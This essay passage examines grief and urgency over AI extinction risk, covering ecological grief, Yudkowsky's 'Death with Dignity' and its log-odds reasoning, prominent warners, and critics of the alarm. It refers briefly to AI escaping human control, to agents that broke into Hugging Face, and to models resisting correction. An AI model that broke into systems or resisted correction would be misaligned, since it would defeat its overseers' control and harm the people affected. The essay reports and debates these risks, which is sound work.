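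People may have more invested in humanity's future than they notice. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they would live a normal lifespan but that the Earth would be destroyed 30 days after they died. He argued that many projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then lose much of their point. If he is right, someone who comes to doubt that humanity will last can lose some of her reasons for working today.

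The people who have published accounts of their grief over AI think about AI a great deal. No poll seems to have measured how many others feel this grief.

### Ecological grief and nuclear despair

Researchers have studied this kind of grief for longer in relation to climate change than to AI. In *Hope and mourning in the Anthropocene*, Ellis and Cunsolo (2018) define ecological grief as grief over experienced or expected ecological losses, such as the loss of a species or a landscape. Between them, they had spent almost 20 years working with Inuit communities in Labrador and farming families in Western Australia.

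Interviewees grieved for places they had lost, for knowledge of the land that was no longer reliable, and for losses still to come. One Inuit hunter was hurt that he would not be able to show his grandchildren the old ways, and kept this to himself. An Australian farmer expected losing the family farm to be "like losing a person".

Cunsolo uses the term "disenfranchised grief" for mourning that people do not openly acknowledge (Undark, *It's Time to Talk About Ecological Grief*, 2019). Something similar happens with AI. One very distressed person wrote online that their wife had no idea anyone held such beliefs about AI, and that they envied her.

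Ellis and Cunsolo hope that shared grief will strengthen people's commitment to the places they love, and suggest that being open to the pain may be necessary to prevent further losses. Their interviews are good evidence that ecological grief exists, but they do not show that it leads people to protect anything. Three years later, Comtesse and colleagues found that most of the evidence still came from interviews and case descriptions, and called for a way to measure the grief. The comparison with AI works best for losses that have already begun. The hunters had seen the sea ice melt, so their grief is more like that of Frost's designers than that of someone who expects extinction.

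The nuclear precedent began in 1962, when Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed survivors of Hiroshima. Many told him that soon after the explosion they stopped feeling anything, although they could see what was happening around them. Lifton called the lasting form of this state psychic numbing. The numbness protected people at first but could leave them withdrawn for years.

He later applied the idea to people who had never been near a bomb, and argued that they lived with the threat of nuclear war by not letting themselves feel it. His interviews don't establish this, because a person who feels no fear may be suppressing it or may have little to suppress. In 1987 the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed surveys about nuclear war and found that most Americans seldom thought or worried about it. Activists differed partly in believing that political action could work.

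Joanna Macy, a scholar of Buddhism and an anti-nuclear campaigner, began running despair workshops in the late 1970s. Participants told one another about their fear and sorrow for the world, then considered what they could do. Macy believed that people use up energy suppressing this pain and recover that energy once they express the pain.

Many participants in despair workshops reported feeling relieved and ready to act. But they had chosen to attend, and nobody seems to have run a trial that randomly assigned people to either a despair workshop or a meeting that went straight to planning. Without such a trial, it is hard to tell whether the mourning itself helped, since the workshops also gave people company and something to do.

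### Whether mourning helps people act

Ellis, Cunsolo and Macy all expect good to come of facing the pain. Their hope depends on an argument along these lines:

1. People who do not acknowledge a loss avoid whatever reminds them of it.
2. Mourning the loss frees the attention and energy that they had spent on avoiding it.
3. They then turn to what they can still protect.

If this is right, campaigners should give people time to mourn before asking them to do anything.

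The claim about avoidance is hard to apply to people who show no grief, because they may have none. In 2002 George Bonanno and colleagues published a study of about 200 older Americans whom researchers had interviewed before their spouse died and up to 18 months afterwards. Nearly half had little distress at any point, and their grief did not surface later. Similarly, someone who reads about AI risk and feels fine may just think the risk is small.

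The idea that mourning frees people goes back to Sigmund Freud, who wrote in 1917 that mourners gradually detach themselves from the person they have lost. Later psychologists called this "grief work" and often treated it as necessary. In a two-year study of 60 widows and widowers, published in 1991, Margaret and Wolfgang Stroebe found that widowers who confronted their loss adjusted better, but widows who avoided it were no more depressed than those who confronted it.

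Mourning also takes up attention. Cholbi says that people's other concerns recede while they attend to a loss, so someone in the early months of grief may have less attention to give to a campaign. He favours the dual process model, in which mourners move back and forth between attending to the loss and working out how to live with it. On that model, people can act before they have finished mourning.

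Popular writers often divide grief into five stages: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. Frost applies them to AI. In denial, a designer laughs at AI pictures of hands with seven fingers. He then gets angry with the people who make the technology, and later bargains by using it for small jobs but never for important code. In depression, he wonders what his career was for. When he reaches acceptance, he can commit to using AI responsibly. Frost stresses that people do not go through the stages in a fixed order.

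Elisabeth Kübler-Ross proposed the stages of grief in 1969 after interviewing dying patients, who were facing their own deaths rather than someone else's. In 2007 Paul Maciejewski and colleagues tested a version of the stages on 233 bereaved people, with yearning in place of bargaining. On average, the responses peaked in the expected order. But acceptance was the most common response from the start, and averages can peak in order even if no one passes through the stages. In *Cautioning Health-Care Professionals*, Stroebe, Schut and Boerner (2017) warn that clinicians still present the stages as a path the bereaved must follow, and want everyone to abandon the stages.

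When people apply the stages of grief to AI, they can also make disagreement look like a psychological problem, because any doubt about the forecast can be counted as denial and any limit on use as bargaining. A designer who says that AI writes bad code may be in denial, but he could also be right. Frost's idea of acceptance includes believing that AI is probably here to stay, whereas some campaigners want to stop parts of its development.

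Climate research offers some evidence on whether grieving people act. Petkovski, Steinrücke and Dominguez-Rodriguez (2026) surveyed 311 Dutch and German adults for *Exploring the relationships between eco-anxiety, eco-guilt, eco-grief, and pro-environmental behavior*. Those with more ecological grief also behaved in more environmentally friendly ways (a correlation of 0.45). But people who grieved were usually anxious too (0.79), and after the researchers adjusted for anxiety and guilt, the link between grief and behaviour was no longer statistically significant. The estimate was still positive, so grief may have a small effect of its own. Many of the behaviours were personal habits, such as eating more organic food, which are very different from putting pressure on a government.

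Other emotions are more closely linked to action than grief is. In two German surveys, people who worried about the climate did more to protect it, while those who felt hopeless did no more than others and had lower well-being (Saalwirth, 2026, *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*). *From individual resilience to collective response*, a 2024 review, cites evidence that anger predicted collective action better than grief or anxiety did, which agrees with the British trial of AI messages.

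Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, surveyed 241 young people in Britain over a year. Compared with a control group, environmental activists and volunteers became more distressed about the climate over the first six months, though their general well-being and hope improved. By twelve months their distress had fallen below its starting level. They were already taking action while their distress rose and fell, so they had not needed to work through it before acting. However, participants chose their own groups, and the researchers did not measure grief itself, only sadness combined with anger and anxiety.

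### Mourning at 10 per cent and at 90 per cent

Nadia is a 30-year-old illustrator who wants children. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in her lifetime and, if there isn't one, a 50 per cent chance that AI will end her trade. Her chance of remaining an illustrator is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. If she raises her estimate of catastrophe to 90 per cent, her chance of remaining an illustrator drops to 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent.

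One objection to mourning is that it treats an uncertain outcome as settled. Nadia puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, so this is a good reason for her not to mourn humanity, which will probably survive if she is right. Fear would suit that risk better, and if she grieves she may, like the soldier's wife, let go of something she was never going to lose. She has more reason to grieve for her trade, which she will probably lose. Someone else, who put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, wrote online that they were more distressed than one would expect from those numbers. Even if humanity survived, they expected AI to end or disrupt much of what they loved, such as writing, thinking and being useful to friends.

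Grief for humanity fits Nadia's forecast of 90 per cent, but she would be wrong to act as if the other 10 per cent were zero. According to shizhenxie's (2026) reading notes, Cholbi discusses in *Grief* how people in anticipatory grief may make irrational medical decisions for a dying relative. Nadia could make a similar mistake by spending all her savings in the month when she feels worst. She can grieve and still put off decisions she can't reverse.

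Other sceptics doubt that the future people mourn was ever available. One commenter argued online that if AI was always likely to end in extinction, that future was a mirage. *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world* gives a more ordinary example, a writer who had hoped to build a national movement for life extension but never got the backing for it. The objection hardly affects Nadia's hopes for a family if the risk is 10 per cent, because that future was likely and still is.

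At 90 per cent, she may have to admit that she never had the future she assumed, but people grieve over such discoveries too. A man who learns that his wife always meant to leave him, for example, has lost the marriage he thought he had. The objection has more effect on whom she blames. If nobody could have prevented the catastrophe, she has less reason to be angry with particular companies than if they could have chosen differently five years ago.

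People can also accept a loss without grieving. One commenter described grief as an avoidable problem and acceptance as a single step, in which you say that all is well and move on. Bonanno's study included widowed people who had little distress, which suggests that many people can do without long mourning, but not that someone already grieving can simply decide to stop. At 10 per cent, Nadia mainly has to accept that she doesn't know what will happen, and she may manage that without grieving.

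If she put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent, she could accept that it is probable and keep trying to prevent it, as Yudkowsky urged in his 2022 post "Death with Dignity". She might also choose not to face her feelings fully. The mother who wrote about her son fears that she would break if she thought too hard about what she expects. She tries to learn how likely the dangers are without dwelling on how they feel, because she thinks her duty is to improve the world rather than feel its sadness.

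## Those who have long been alarmed, and the choice between despair and resolve

Several of the best-known people who warn about AI think humanity may not survive it, but they keep working. In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed a way to keep working without expecting to win, which motivated some readers and left others in despair. Critics of the alarm attribute it to the AI industry's inflated view of itself, or to an old human habit of expecting the end of the world.

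### How the warners describe their own position

Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the institute that became MIRI to build it. Within a few years he concluded that an AI with the wrong aims would be a disaster. In a 2023 article for Time, he wrote that insiders were talking about the grief of seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she would not get to grow up. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he does not save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around.

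The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out some conditions. *Book Review*, a long summary on LessWrong, includes them: everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, using anything close to current techniques. The reviewer agrees, except that he would add "probably". Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI need not hate people to kill them, because if it doesn't care about them and uses the world's resources for its own ends, they tend to die as a side effect.

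The book can also be hopeful because its claim is conditional. Chapter 14 is titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope", according to *AI Ethics* from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas. The hope is that governments will stop anyone from building superintelligence until someone can guarantee that it will have the intended aims. The Texas reviewers agree that psychological pressures are pushing developers to proceed recklessly, but they are less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone can reverse this.

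This hope in politics is fairly new. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that getting people to listen was not the main problem, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world a year or so later. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) saw "a glimmer of hope" in the wider discussion of extinction that followed ChatGPT and expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. A binding international freeze would address Yudkowsky's objection because it would apply to every company.

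MIRI's allies disagree about how blunt to be. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes incrementalists who prefer a moderate tone that preserves good relations with universities, companies and governments, whereas MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious phrasing. A Lawfare review calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the intended aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

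Geoffrey Hinton spent most of his career building the technology he now warns about. When he left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. He consoled himself with the excuse that someone else would have done it if he hadn't. After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, he said he feels regret but not guilt. He explained that guilt is for something you knew was wrong, while regret is for something you would do again but that may turn out badly.

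His probability estimates are less clear. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. He has also said that he would put the risk above 50 per cent if he did not allow for the views of less worried colleagues. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that another researcher's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade was "not unreasonable", as the science writer Philip Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Spread evenly, a 10 to 20 per cent risk over 30 years is only about 3 to 7 per cent per decade. Hinton may have become more worried, may expect most of the danger to come early, or may have meant only that the higher figure was defensible.

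Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has written more about the psychology of changing his mind. In an August 2023 blog post, he wrote that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years but had not taken them seriously enough. He found it hard to accept that work he was proud of might do great harm. That May he had told the BBC he felt "lost". In later interviews he recalled thinking about his grandson, then little more than a year old, and realising he could not be sure the boy would have a life in 20 years. He credits concern for his family with getting him past his reluctance. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop safer AI.

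Hinton and Bengio are probably sincere, since concluding that your life's work may be dangerous is uncomfortable. But their expertise doesn't settle whether they are right, because LeCun won the same award for closely related work and disagrees with them.

People with no public role write about their families in similar terms. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a new parent doubts that their daughter will have an adolescence. The writer's wife told the baby in a letter that she did not know whether they could offer her a good world, but that "at the very least, we can offer you a house filled with love."

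### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system automatically makes itself more capable. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

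Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on giving AI the intended aims) at Anthropic, replied that AI could kill humanity and put the chance at over 10 per cent in the next decade. His reply supports Coxon's claim about what insiders believe, though one senior colleague cannot speak for thousands of employees.

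Politicians responded within two days. VandeHei and Allen report that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given much the same warning before and drawn far less attention. VandeHei and Allen point to Coxon's tone and timing, since the Hugging Face incident had already rattled Washington. Ball suggests that the posts may have been a final straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives. Both explanations could be true, and a single event can't show how much each contributed.

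Coxon also answered people who hear such warnings as advertising. He left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he is right about superintelligence.

### The argument of "Death with Dignity"

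Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, framed as an announcement of MIRI's new strategy. Because of the date, many readers wondered whether he was joking. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and a closing answer about April Fool's Day were jokes.

1. Humanity is very unlikely to survive superintelligence. Nobody has a workable plan for giving it the intended aims, and nobody is on course to find one.
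2. People in such a position are tempted to assume some lucky fact that would make their own plan work. If they keep doing this, they lose touch with reality.
3. They can instead value an effort by how far it raises the log odds of survival. Yudkowsky calls this gain "dignity".
4. An effort can raise the log odds while survival stays very improbable. A person can therefore do worthwhile work without expecting to win.

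Yudkowsky's warning about lucky assumptions is useful even to someone who rejects his forecast. Suppose a researcher's plan works only if a rival company shares its methods, a government waits two years and an untested technique works on much larger systems. If each has a 20 per cent chance, independently of the others, the plan has a 0.8 per cent chance of being any use. After a few months of work, she may have stopped noticing that she assumed all three. Yudkowsky thinks people should make at most one such assumption, ever. He would rather they built skills and honest working relationships that would help if luck came from an unexpected source.

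He does not tell anyone to accept death quietly. He also rejects lying to keep people calm and breaking ethical rules in desperation, because he thinks such schemes almost never work and leave people unable to trust one another when an opportunity appears. He admits that he had burned himself out somewhat and was now trying a little less hard.

### Percentage points or log odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, *p*/(1 − *p*). A 1 per cent chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. The base-2 logarithm of the odds is the log odds in bits, so doubling the odds always adds one bit.

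| Chance of survival before | After | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

Raising humanity's chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent adds log₂[(2/98) ÷ (1/99)], or about 1.01 bits, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent adds log₂[(51/49) ÷ (50/50)], or about 0.06. The first improvement is more than 17 times as large in bits, but each saves humanity in one extra case out of a hundred, so someone who cares only about whether people survive should value the two equally.

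The case for counting bits is that they add up. Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 999 and ten separate projects would each double them. All ten would multiply the odds by 1,024 and bring the chance of survival to about 51 per cent. Measured in percentage points, the first project adds 0.1 and the last adds nearly 17, although the projects are interchangeable. Counting bits gives each project the same credit and gives people working on the early ones a reason not to quit.

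But the total depends on all ten projects happening. If only the first happens, the gain is a tenth of a percentage point. Bits are therefore a good measure of progress when many contributions will build on one another, but they overstate it otherwise.

The two measures can also rank projects differently for someone who is unsure how bad the situation is. Suppose she thinks humanity's chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. One project would help only in the grim case, raising the chance from 1 to 2 per cent. Another would help only in the milder case, raising it from 50 to 60 per cent. In percentage points, the project for the milder case is ten times as good, with an average gain of 5 points against 0.5. In bits, the project for the grim case is better, with an average gain of 0.51 against 0.29. If she chose by bits, she would give up a much larger increase in the chance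 of saving everyone.

A reader of the essay made a related objection. A gamble equally likely to leave the chance of survival at 0.1 or 1 per cent gives an overall chance of 0.55 per cent. The gamble is better than a certain 0.5 per cent, but its average log odds are worse. Yudkowsky replied that absolute probability is what matters in the long run. He recommended maximising log odds in the short run, while the chance is very low and more opportunities to improve it are likely to come.

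He seems to have followed the same rule himself. He wrote that he fought hardest when survival looked about 50 per cent likely, where one extra bit of log odds adds almost 17 percentage points, compared with about one point when survival is 1 per cent likely. The probability of survival should decide which project a person chooses. Log odds are useful for keeping count, and may help someone stay motivated when every probability she can affect rounds to zero.

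### Readers who lost heart, and readers who doubted the odds

The essay drew a great many votes and some very unhappy comments. One reader said it made them cry, and another thought it amounted to giving up. A third wrote that learning there was no plan had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem themselves.

Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the "dying with dignity" strategy but objects to its name. When he searched for the phrase, he found pages about terminally ill patients ending their own lives, which suggests resignation. He prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which unlikely cards, her "outs", would still let her win, and plays so that she will be ready if one comes. Ladish finds this much more motivating because the player knows the odds and is still trying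 to win.

In the discussion under his post, Ladish mentioned a leading researcher who had become less motivated because of Yudkowsky's constant message that all plans will fail. He did not know how common that was. Nobody seems to have measured the essay's effect on its readers, so the evidence consists of comments from people who felt strongly enough to write them and one second-hand report.

His alternative also has a weakness. Nobody can list all the ways AI might turn out well in the way a card player can list the cards left in her deck. Someone who thinks she has found humanity's only out may take terrible risks for it and ruin chances she never noticed. Ladish replied that the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans at all.

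Other readers wanted to know where the near-zero odds came from. Yudkowsky mostly assumes them in the essay, and he did not publish his long list of supporting arguments until that June. Not all of his colleagues were as pessimistic. A MIRI employee had surveyed the staff the year before, and only five researchers answered. They put the chance that misdirected AI would ruin most of the future's value at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. One reader of the essay put humanity's chance of success at about 30 per cent. At those odds, ordinary hope is reasonable and nobody needs a special measure to justify making an effort.

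In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer asks whether clear thinking really leads to such low odds of survival, given how much nobody knows yet, and what would follow if it did. In the thought experiment *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something unimaginably bad if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying, but multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm seems to require you to pay. Speyer points out that the same reasoning applies to enormous benefits. If survival is that improbable, the vast value of a good future is a poor reason to spend your last years working for it.

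Speyer's objection depends on how small the chance is. He notes that a short car journey has roughly a one in a hundred million risk of a serious crash, and that wearing a seat belt is still worthwhile. A 1 per cent chance of survival is a million times larger than that risk. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* argues that people should keep choosing whatever has the best expected results, even if humanity is probably doomed, and that feeling terrible about things they can't influence doesn't help.

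*MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* describes people who believe nothing they do has a decent chance of working, and who then lie in bed depressed or spend their salaries on short-term pleasures. The post says that ideally they would change their psychology, but that the record suggests this is really hard. Research on fear appeals also suggests that people who see no effective response will turn away.

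Still, people do sometimes resist without hope of winning. The sociologist Rachel Einwohner argued in 2003 that Jewish fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto took up arms in 1943 once they had concluded that the Germans would kill them all. They did not expect to win, and saw resistance as a matter of honour. Several hundred of the some 50,000 people still in the ghetto fought, though many others resisted by hiding. Unlike a researcher who reads about AI alone at night, the fighters could see their enemy and were alongside friends who had made the same choice.

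In 2003 the psychologist Carsten Wrosch and colleagues reported that people who found it easier to let go of unattainable goals and take up new ones had higher well-being. Yudkowsky's proposal could work in a similar way, since a person who can't expect to save the world can still expect to improve its odds. It would fail for anyone who, like Ladish, hears the word "dying" but doesn't take in the rest of the proposal.

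### "Dying with Whimsy"

A later LessWrong post, "Dying with Whimsy", responds more lightly to a gloomy forecast. Its author expects AI to transform the world radically within one to four years, though perhaps ten years later than that, and puts the chance of doom at 50:50. This is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky's essay, but the author feels that an individual can do little to change the outcome, and so asks what a good short life would look like.

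The advice is to do whatever useful work one can without burning out, and otherwise to stop postponing things like taking a trip, singing karaoke, or wearing the cat ears one always wanted to wear. The author used to believe in saving hard, delaying pleasures and never seeming odd, but now considers that an extreme waste of whatever time is left. The author adds in a footnote that people should not risk their lives, because things may still turn out fine.

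Yudkowsky gives people a new way to measure how they are doing, and "Dying with Whimsy" lets them measure it less often. "Dying with Whimsy" may suit someone who has no special skill to offer and is making herself ill with guilt over it. Most of its advice, such as singing karaoke, would do little harm if the forecast is wrong. Spending one's savings is riskier, because at 50:50 odds, people who did so would have an even chance of living on without the money.

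One commenter wondered whether it might be cowardly or lazy to settle into enjoying oneself if particular people are creating the danger and others could stop them. Another found the post emotionally healthy but worried that it discussed doom as though it were nearly certain. The author's own figure of a 50 per cent chance of survival supports that complaint, because it leaves a great deal worth working for.

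### The charge that the industry invented the alarm

Ball thinks all of these people are responding to a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a political scramble, given that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made similar claims in 2014 and Stephen Hawking repeated them for years. He is dismayed that so few commentators asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and that the rest assumed the people who make the technology must know best.

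In Ball's account, technology companies took advantage of a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and of a political culture that is bad at questioning scientists and technologists. They promoted a myth of super-smart men whose creations ordinary people cannot understand. The danger then makes these men look impressive, because only a genius could build something so terrible. If technical progress is also inevitable, as the companies like to imply, nobody else has much say in what happens. He thinks the companies have promoted the myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves.

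This is a better argument than the common complaint that extinction warnings are marketing, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Coxon could sincerely give up his shares and still have absorbed his employers' view of their own importance. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". An engineer who trains models knows things about them that outsiders don't, including how unreleased ones behave, but that gives him no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a rogue system, or whether one could defeat eight billion people.

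Ball's view has some historical support. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic said they feared what careless developers might do, and each company presented itself as a safer builder. In 2023 Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in highly capable AI and had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. The people who warn about superintelligence and those who sell AI have therefore long shared ideas, friends and money.

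But Altman's remark suggests that the ideas moved from people alarmed about AI to the industry, at least at first. Wiener, Turing and Good worried about machines escaping human control decades before any of these companies existed. MIRI now wants governments to stop the companies from building what they are trying to build, which an industry would have little reason to arrange. And if fear was meant to help sales, it has worked badly. VandeHei and Allen found the companies "in full panic" over public dislike of AI and the prospect that both parties would rush to slow or stop it.

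Ball says the real counter-argument to the alarm concerns its framing, not its probabilities. Reporters could act on that by asking people outside the industry, such as historians and security specialists, which parts of the story they find plausible. They could also ask who gains from the belief that nobody can stop the technology. But the danger could be real even if the picture of genius and inevitability around it is false. To show that AI won't kill everyone, as Ball's headline promises, someone has to find a faulty step in the argument about control.

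### Readings of AI alarm as end-times belief

Scholars of religion had noticed similarities between hopes for AI and religious belief long before 2026. Robert Geraci argued in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that popular writers on robotics and AI had adopted the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. They expected a flawed world to give way soon to a perfect one, where people would live on in new and better bodies. His main examples, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, looked forward to the change. The anthropologist Beth Singler has since written about the despair that the same expectation can bring.

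Similarities among the alarmed are easy to find. "Dying with Whimsy" describes a feeling that "we are nearing the end-times with AI". Speyer wrote his piece as a speech for a secular solstice, a gathering with songs and speeches. Many members of the community have read their founding author's long essays from beginning to end, and members expect either utopia or extinction, perhaps within a few years.

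Yudkowsky differs from believers in most end-times traditions, who expect the faithful to be saved. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including those who warned about it. He told his readers to decide which world they live in only by working out what is true, and some of them replied in the comments that his odds were wrong. A sociologist might answer that plenty of religious groups value truth and argue among themselves, and that gathering to sing in midwinter meets a need whatever the participants believe about AI.

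Such readings can explain why the belief appeals to people and how it spreads. One LessWrong reader had a brother who decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky's circle struck him as a cult. That impression gave him a reason to give less weight to what the group says, but a small calculation shows that it didn't give him a reason to think AI is safe.

Suppose someone starts with a 5 per cent probability that AI poses a grave danger, or odds of 1 to 19. Then she learns that a group of clever people is warning of it. If they would certainly warn of a real danger, and had a one in three chance of warning even if there were none, the warning triples the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. Now a sociologist convinces her that these people would have predicted the end of the world regardless. The warning is then no evidence either way, and she should go back to 5 per cent. She has no reason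 to go lower, or to ignore evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the group, such as the behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Optimists can have motives for their beliefs too. The enthusiasts Geraci describes expected paradise, and people may dismiss talk of extinction because it frightens them or because their salaries depend on AI. But a motive for holding a belief isn't enough to refute it, or both sides would be wrong.

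Every preacher who named a date for the end of the world has been wrong so far, but this is weaker evidence against warnings about AI than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction. Hubinger also gave a probability, whereas the preachers claimed certainty. If humanity reaches 2036 unharmed, someone who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance will have thought this outcome 90 per cent likely, and someone who gave extinction a 0.1 per cent chance will have thought it 99.9 per cent likely. Survival would therefore favour the sceptic by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

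People who have long been alarmed about AI can't name a decade in which their forecast would be clearly refuted, and that is a fair complaint against them. They could address this by making predictions that can be tested long before any catastrophe, such as whether new models will resist correction more often than old ones, and by publishing the results when those predictions turn out to be wrong.

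## Urgency: acting as if time is short

Someone who thinks AI could soon escape human control has to decide how fast to work and what to put off. Short deadlines favour quick campaigns, but a slower project can be the wiser choice if it has a better chance of success, even if it will probably come too late. Haste also wears campaigners out and can damage their credibility. A few people have taken the idea of an emergency to extremes.

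### Judging that time is short and feeling it

Urgency can be a judgement or a feeling, and a person can have either without the other. A surgeon may know that her patient will die within the hour without an operation and still work calmly. A man running for a train may feel frantic even though another leaves in ten minutes.

People who expect AI to transform the world soon may go most of the day without feeling that time is short. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, describes moving between a "Fast World", where life as she knows it has only a few years left, and a "Slow World", where there is always more time. She can stay in the Fast World for minutes or hours before her mind snaps back, "like I'm pulling my hand out of ice water".

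People can also feel urgency without believing that time is short. Someone who spends her evenings reading anxious posts may feel that everything must happen this month, yet think superintelligence is 30 years away. An organiser at PauseAI US, a campaign group, suspects that some activists repeat "three years" as a mantra for how long they have to keep going, whether or not they have good evidence for the date.

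### The deadlines of 2026

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. When asked how long they had to act, he replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which cites NBC News. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports that Bernie Sanders, who had invited Hinton, saw a growing sense of urgency among members.

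The year Hinton gave is for putting safeguards in place. He said many researchers now expect superintelligence within a few years, but he did not say it would arrive by that year. The two timelines are consistent if safeguards take a long time to write, pass and enforce. In KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023), he had already said that AI more intelligent than people was "maybe only five years away", which would be 2028.

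Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a vaguer statement in November, writing that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He did not say the chance to act would close after that year. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded that action "can't wait until 2027", as the progressive news site Common Dreams reports.

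A deadline is not much use unless people have something to do before it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained to his followers that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to step in. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiated a deal with China. In a separate post, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He added that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than for AI that improves itself.

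Forecasts of AI progress differ by more than a decade. In July 2026 forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited in The Week's *The god in the machine*, gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, thinks there is no risk of superintelligence and that the danger comes from the people who control AI.

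The same survey gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, according to Time's *How OpenAI's Sam Altman Is Thinking About AGI and Superintelligence in 2025* (2025). Someone who accepts both figures has some reason to prepare for a very short wait, but more reason to prepare for a long one.

### Whether to sprint or to build

Suppose a campaigner wants a law that would make AI safer. She could run a quick campaign, which has a 2 per cent chance of helping no matter when the deadline falls. Or she could build an organisation, which has a 10 per cent chance of helping, but only if more than three years are left. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

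If *p* is the chance that she has more than three years, the slower project has a 0.10 × *p* chance of helping. This is higher than 0.02 when *p* is above 0.2.

| Chance of having more than three years | Quick campaign helps | Slower project helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30% | 2% | 3% |
| 50% | 2% | 5% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% |

If the chance of running out of time is 30 per cent a year, she thinks the slower project will probably come too late, but it is still the better choice. Assuming the risk is the same in each of the next three years, it would have to exceed about 42 per cent a year for the quick campaign to be better. Someone who takes Hinton's "maybe a year" literally would put the risk well above that, and should choose the quick campaign.

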